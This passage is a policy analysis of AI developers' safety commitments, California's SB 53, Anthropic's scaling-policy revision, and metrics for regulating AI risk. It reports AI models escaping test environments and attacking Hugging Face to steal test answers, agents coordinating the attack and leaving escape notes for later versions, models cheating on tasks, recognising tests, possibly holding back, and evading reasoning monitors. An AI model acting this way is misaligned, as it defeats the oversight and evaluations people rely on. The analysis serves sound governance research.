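A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The low score for security is therefore weak evidence about how well the companies guarded their models.

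The commitment on public reporting is the clearest test of compliance, because a company that publishes nothing has broken its promise. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. The commitments applied only to new models more powerful than earlier ones, so a few companies may have had nothing to report. Even so, the contrast suggests that companies kept promises more reliably when doing so also helped sell their products.

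Narrow commitments did not consistently rank higher than broad ones. Labelling, rewards for reporting flaws and weight security are all fairly narrow, yet labelling ranked first, rewards second to last and weight security last. The vaguest commitment, which included "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", ranked near the middle, partly because Wang and colleagues gave credit for almost any constructive step. Meta earned the point on children for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

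The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent, but the members were also the leading developers and had more staff and public attention. Many of them might have tested their models and published the results without a promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success and require companies to report on their progress.

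### OpenAI's computing pledge

Outsiders cannot check a numerical promise if only the company can see the figures behind it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. In a reply to Leike, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure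 for computing power.

The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and later had a million, the 20,000 promised to the team would be only 2 percent of the total. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep its promise by giving the computing power to other alignment researchers. A legal version of this duty would need to define which chips and which research count, set a yearly minimum, and let an auditor inspect the records. Even then, the auditor would measure how much computing power researchers used rather than what they learned.

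### California's law in its first year

SB 53 made companies' published frameworks enforceable from January 2026. Its supporters also expected it to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to trust companies to design their own risk management while letting government verify what they claim. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives companies' reports.

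The law led to new publications, but not always to stronger promises. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which SaferAI judged less comprehensive than the company's existing voluntary policy. This would be expected if companies promise less when a regulator can fine them, but one case is weak evidence.

Much of the other information does not reach the public. Large developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to report on safety incidents to the legislature and the governor from 2027, but to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's framework with its published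 reports, but usually not with what its staff do.

#### An alleged breach

The first prominent accusation came from such a comparison. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

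OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. But it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the report released with the model.

This shows that a company's own promises can be hard to enforce. To win in court, the attorney general would have to prove what an ambiguous sentence required and that the model met the condition. A company has a considerable advantage if it wrote the sentence, tested the model and later clarified what it had meant. Three months earlier, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the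 attorney general's suspicions. By early December 2026, no company appeared to have been penalized under SB 53, but that is poor evidence that every company had complied.

#### An incident outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

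At a hearing in August, a state official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control, like a theft of weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so lawyers disagree about the details. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that state reporting laws arguably did not apply, and would require very little information even if they did.

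Both parts of the law therefore failed here. OpenAI had a framework, but its agents had been breaking out for months before the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The reporting duty was precise, but lawmakers had tied it to injuries, so it did not cover one of the most serious loss-of-control incidents yet. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, also voluntarily.

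A group of state attorneys general began to investigate anyway. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asked OpenAI for its policies on safe testing, any internal complaints about safeguards, and all materials on models that had left notes telling later versions how to escape their restrictions. If OpenAI complies, the attorneys general will see far more than SB 53 makes public, but only after the event.

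OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up standards for independent assessments of AI systems and a state register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). California had relied on companies' own frameworks for less than a year when Newsom recommended adding focused requirements in November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and widen incident reporting. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

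### Did the leading developers weaken their promises?

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments over the past two years. It does not name the developers, but they are presumably Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The claim is largely accurate for the companies' written commitments but less certain for their conduct.

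Google DeepMind's case is the easiest to check, because SaferAI compared two versions of its framework line by line. In the older version, one threshold applied if a model substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The newer version dropped the figure and the dates. It also replaced a promise that safety cases "will be updated" with a statement that they "may be updated if deemed necessary", and it allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Google DeepMind presented the revision as a strengthening, and it did add a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it weakened the company's commitments on some other risks.

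In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It published a long explanation, so outsiders can at least judge its reasons.

The charge that OpenAI worked around a commitment rests largely on the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex. There is also some evidence that OpenAI withdrew a commitment. An early version of its framework promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but SaferAI could not find that promise in the later version. OpenAI may still do this work, even if the promise is gone.

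The pattern extends beyond these three companies. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version in August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds.

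Some of these revisions may have corrected badly designed promises. A company that discovers that a threshold measures the wrong ability ought to change it. But a company facing commercial pressure would also change its thresholds, and readers cannot tell which reason led to a change without an explanation. SB 53 now requires companies to justify such changes publicly, which should at least make weak reasons easier to spot.

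### What would link a score to actual risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that evidence on how well risk management works in practice remains limited. It also found that developers know far more about their models and safeguards than governments or independent researchers do. Better scoring of public documents would not close this information gap.

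The first step would be to check whether companies do what their frameworks describe. If a company promised to test every model before release, for example, an auditor with access to internal records could count the models released in a year and how many of them had undergone the tests. The company's score would then be based on what it did rather than what it promised.

Researchers would then need an outcome to compare it with. Catastrophes are too rare to use, so researchers would have to rely on earlier signs of danger, such as how often models escape test environments or how long independent testers need to get past a safeguard. Companies' own incident counts could easily mislead. Suppose one company's models escape ten times in a year and its monitors catch nine, while another's escape forty times and its monitors catch four. The safer company would report more than twice as many incidents.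 To avoid this, the same outside team could run identical tests at every company and measure how many escapes the monitors missed.

Even with good data, with only twelve companies, the correlation between scores and incident rates would have to be stronger than about 0.58, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison would also be confounded, because the companies that write the most detailed frameworks tend to build the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. Better frameworks could therefore be associated with more incidents even if they prevented many.

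If outside testers measured each company's safeguards every three months, researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare changes at companies that adopted a particular measure with changes at those that did not. The measure would have to be specific enough for testers to know when a company adopted it. New models would complicate the comparison, since a company might strengthen a safeguard in the same month that it released a model better at evading it. Testers could reduce this problem by trying the old and new safeguards on the same model.

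## Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has given the most detailed inside account of how a safety framework affects a company's work. He describes which of the RSP's goals changed what staff did, which confused them, and which put pressure on the company to judge its own models leniently.

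Karnofsky is far from neutral. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on this one, and began pushing for the revision a month later. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company. His job let him see decisions that outsiders could not, and he admits several mistakes of his own. But some of his admissions also help his case. His statement that the old policy distorted the company's risk assessments embarrasses Anthropic, but it is also one of his main arguments for the new policy.

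### How the original policy worked

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's core as if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have a corresponding set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

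Anthropic was supposed to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an exception. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

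The policy was therefore a comprehensive framework that contained several focused requirements. Anthropic wrote these requirements itself, judged whether it had met them, and could change them.

### Blocking help with weapons

Karnofsky's best example of success concerns jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get help a model would normally refuse. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models highly resistant to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. The company developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

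Besides developing the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partner companies offering the models applied the same rules. These people had different managers and priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common, publicly announced goal, and a Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

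Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and published a report explaining why it thought they were adequate. According to Karnofsky, the report became a safeguard, because staff who wanted to weaken a protection knew they would have to justify the change in the next update.

He calls this only a partial success and is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low. A clear goal helped many teams build a safeguard together, but it did not ensure that anyone would notice a gap in it.

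### Security and basic precautions

The ASL-3 security goal had more mixed results. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Weights are very large files, so these limits give the company more time to catch a thief.

Staff disagreed about what the goal meant. Some thought the company was trying to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the goal did not cover such employees. He believes Anthropic probably met this easier standard even without the limits on data transfer.

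Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of distortion. A clearer goal would have settled the argument about insiders, but it could have drawn even more effort away from basic security. Karnofsky still thinks the transfer limits were a reasonable bet, but nobody has published a comparison of what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere.

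### Goals that seemed out of reach

The higher safety levels caused more serious problems. Anthropic had not defined them in detail, but staff generally understood that they would require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic also cites RAND's judgement that the top security level is not currently possible.

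Work on these levels lacked the urgency of the earlier push for ASL-3. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope that the thresholds were still far away.

The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to stop while its competitors continued. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were not capable enough to cross a threshold, or that safeguards would be ready in time. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision. But a company under this pressure could reach the wrong conclusion without lying, for example by choosing an easier test or interpreting a borderline result favourably.

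Karnofsky concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it will still seem worth the effort if circumstances change. The table summarises how he judges his examples.

| Goal | Ambitious | Achievable | Robustly beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks aimed at weapons | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Protect weights, excluding sophisticated insiders | Not very | Yes | Debatable |
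| Protect weights, including sophisticated insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Debatable |
| Meet the higher safety levels alone | Yes | No | No, if it meant slowing down alone |

Even Karnofsky's best example does not clearly meet all three conditions. Achievability is also an odd test for a safety measure. He argues by analogy that a runner trying to beat their own record will run faster than one trying for a world record. The analogy works if every improvement helps, as with many kinds of misuse, but it is less convincing when a safeguard has to reach a certain standard to work at all. For example, a company could double the cost of stealing its weights and still lose them to a state that can easily pay.

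### The grey zone

Anthropic had expected to get a clear warning when a model crossed one of the thresholds, and to use that evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act. Instead, it was in what Karnofsky calls a grey zone, where it could no longer show that the risk was low but could not show that it was high either.

Biological weapons are his main example. Anthropic's models became capable enough to pass most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe. But passing these tests does not show that a novice could use the models to make a weapon. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

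Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this zone. He thinks a developer that paused alone would look alarmist and might only help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

When a government regulates models in the grey zone, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must show that the risk is low before releasing a model, it will have to hold the model back. If the government must show that the risk is high, as it would under Anthropic's draft bill, the release will probably go ahead on the same evidence.

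### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all frontier developers should do. Williams and Freund stress that the new version did not lower any of the company's existing safeguards. Its main changes concern future safeguards.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No commitment to pause |
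| Protection of weights from state hackers | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic had to argue that it had made the risks acceptable | One threshold; Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap |
| Overall level of risk | No regular public assessment | A risk report every three to six months |

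The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress but calls the goals nonbinding. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This is much more specific than the old ASL-4 standard, which Anthropic never clearly defined, but it is also less binding.

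Anthropic's risk reports cover both its public models and powerful models it uses only internally, and they explain why the company decided to proceed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, was won over by how much the August one disclosed, some of it alarming. The reports' main weakness is that Anthropic writes them. The policy requires outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report, although Anthropic has also invited reviews when it did not have to.

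### Can a company commit itself?

Many people had understood the policy as a promise to stop if models became too dangerous. Critics of the revision say Anthropic employees repeatedly described it to them as binding, and that people made career decisions because of it. They argue that a company hasn't really made a commitment if it can rewrite the terms when they become burdensome.

Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025 without defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website but did not mention it in its main summary of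 revisions.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it would pause on its own, and says he shares responsibility for the change. But he says he never saw a pause by one company as a goal of these policies, which were meant to encourage better safeguards and inform regulation. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming any loosening is bad. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy at will, because this revision took about a year. He thinks public goals should still have some force because missing them would embarrass the company and count against staff in performance reviews.

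The year of work is weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that Anthropic found the policy hard to change, but the company still finished the revision before the old version had forced it to pause.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to support it after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind if it ever had to pause. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to claim that its models added little risk. They preferred Anthropic to admit openly that it would probably not pause, though they worried that competitors would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argued that a company that blames competition for its decision should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

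Karnofsky agrees that the public cannot leave these risks to the companies. This matters more to a legislator than whether Anthropic broke its word, because Karnofsky and his critics both expect voluntary promises to fail when keeping them would put a company far behind its competitors.

### The threshold for faster AI research

AI's contribution to AI research soon tested the new policy. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold again.

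Anthropic's evidence was weak at first. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had already removed its pause commitment by then, so removing it was not enough to produce a convincing assessment.

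In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

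In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was true of the central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. A speed-up of 1.97 falls below a threshold of two but is hardly safer than one of 2.03.

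That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in research.

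Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a real drawback of transparency, but it also gives a company a reason to hide the evidence a regulator would most need.

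METR's independence matters more when readers have to trust its judgement. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also controls the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of another part of the August report. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

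On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The November statement fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would assess its models more honestly if crossing a threshold no longer meant a pause. But METR had just published its own estimate, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which can expose a company to legal liability if it misleads investors. Either could have prompted the statement. Crossing the threshold also had weaker consequences than under the old policy, which by Karnofsky's account would have required a pause or slowdown at a comparable level.

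### What one company's experience can establish

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Many of its staff worry about catastrophic risks and might have built strong classifiers anyway. Some competitors also built classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic presents this as an effect of the policy, but those companies may have been responding to the same danger.

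Comparing Karnofsky's examples is more informative than looking at any one of them. The examples come from the same company under the same leaders, so a strong safety culture cannot explain why the classifiers went better than the security work. However, the tasks differed in difficulty, and Karnofsky chose the examples after deciding that the policy needed to change.

Anthropic's experience is most useful as a counterexample to the claim that voluntary thresholds can reliably bind a company. Anthropic seemed more likely than most to keep to such thresholds, since it invented its own and employed people who believed in them. Yet it withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had ever required it to pause. Developers less interested in safety would probably not keep such a promise for longer.

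Anthropic's experience is less informative about binding law. Karnofsky objects to pausing mainly because competitors would carry on, and a law covering all of them would remove much of that problem, at least within one country. If governments wanted to keep risks low, he would favor something like drug approval, in which developers must argue that their models are safe but can choose how to make them so. He would require specific safeguards only where people already know fairly well what works, as with much of ASL-3. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, although Karnofsky reached his view by trying to run a framework inside a company.

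Other developers' records could test his account. If specific goals drive the work, companies that adopted a goal requiring classifiers should have started building them soon afterward, and companies without such a goal should have started later or not at all.

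## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough to regulate by metrics

Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research depended on whether one uncertain figure was just above or just below two. Many duties based on metrics have the same difficulty, because nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly. Regulators have to use proxies, such as the computing power used to train a model, its score on a hacking test, or how fast its developer fixes security flaws.

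### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The developer can also estimate it before training, so a law can impose duties before a dangerous model exists.

The weakness of this measure is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that some of these models advanced the frontier and some used far less than 10²⁶ operations. It also quoted Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying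 that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute.

SB 53 may still require a framework from the company that made these models, because that duty applies to a large company if even one of its models is above the threshold. But the law uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model", so duties tied to that term, such as the report due at release, may not apply to the company's smaller models. The law would not cover a developer that kept every model below the threshold.

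McCandlish also said the Hugging Face attack fell outside regulation because regulation relied on the compute threshold. If he is right, the attack would not have been reportable even without SB 53's requirement of death or injury.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A lower threshold would also become outdated. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 10²⁵. A trigger based on research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would not need adjusting to account for efficiency gains.

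Compute figures are fairly hard to falsify if a regulator can see the records, but companies normally keep them secret. A developer could also stay below a compute threshold without misreporting anything, as OpenAI almost certainly did with o1-mini. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

### Pretraining loss and combined scores

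In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. The figures he used, published in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, support his point. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

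| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might lead them to use more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

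A combined score reflects the second stage, but developers can train their models to do well on its benchmarks. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, acknowledges that this can make the index overestimate some models. Epoch runs some tests itself, which helps when developers report only their best results but not when they train for the benchmarks. Combined scores can also hide important differences. thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's two newest models scored almost the same on the company's version of the index, yet OpenAI judged that only Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

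The scale of a capability index is a further problem for proposals such as the SAFE AI Act, which would let an agency limit how fast models gain capabilities. Ten points near the bottom of an index may not represent the same improvement as ten near the top, so the effect of a yearly limit would depend on how statisticians had built the scale.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Testers can measure a danger more directly by having a model attempt something harmful in a safe setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into.

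In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range with weak defences. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. The table uses figures from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

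| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A law that required stronger safeguards once a model could solve Zero Energy would have been triggered with almost no warning, because the success rate went from zero to 100 percent in one generation. The success rate is also the same for the two Astra models, although they still differ in time and cost.

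The result does not show that these models could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons, including that the network was small, nobody was defending it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed. The test therefore gives a rough minimum, but no maximum, for what the models can do under those conditions.

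Tests with several levels of difficulty should stay useful for longer. On one such test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on "Hard" tasks rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, while neither model solved an "Elite" task. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved a smaller share of the "Easy" tasks, 14 percent, than of the "Hard" ones. Lawmakers therefore could not assume that a model would do better on easier levels than on harder ones.

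Published test questions can also leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. That version will become outdated once newer models train on descriptions of those flaws. A regulator that relies on such tests has to keep paying people to write new ones.

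#### When a model cheats

METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, but over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered neither figure robust. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would be well below or far above it depending on how cheating was scored. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues said in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

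#### When a model recognises a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on dangerous tasks than it could. Either would make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such evasion makes it harder for testers to tell when the model has recognised a test.

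Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, recognised tests so often that Apollo's results were of limited use, Transformer reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results show how hard such tests can be to interpret. OpenAI's tests for its "High" threshold found a slight decline from the previous model, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi guesses that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the results. A regulator would have to decide which results to believe.

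More realistic tests should help. OpenAI takes real conversations that users had with an older model and has a new model write the replies. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognised the company's ordinary tests as tests with 99.72 percent probability, and the new method reduced this sharply. For all but one type of misbehaviour, the rates OpenAI predicted were within a factor of ten of the rates after release. That is useful for finding problems but too imprecise for a strict limit, since a predicted rate of one failure in 10,000 could turn out to be nearly one in 1,000. An outside tester would also need access to users' conversations to use this method.

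### Trials of how much a model helps a novice

For biological and chemical weapons, the main concern is often how much a model helps a person, which researchers call uplift. They can measure it with a randomised trial in which people without relevant training all have internet access, and a randomly chosen group can also use the model. As the Frontier Model Forum describes, both groups then attempt simulated versions of the main steps in making a weapon, and researchers compare their success rates.

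A law would need to specify whether uplift means the absolute or the relative increase in the success rate. If a model raises the rate from 10 to 25 percent, uplift is 15 percentage points, or 2.5-fold. If it raises the rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, uplift is 0.9 percentage points, but tenfold.

Anthropic published one such trial with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had the model scored 63 percent.

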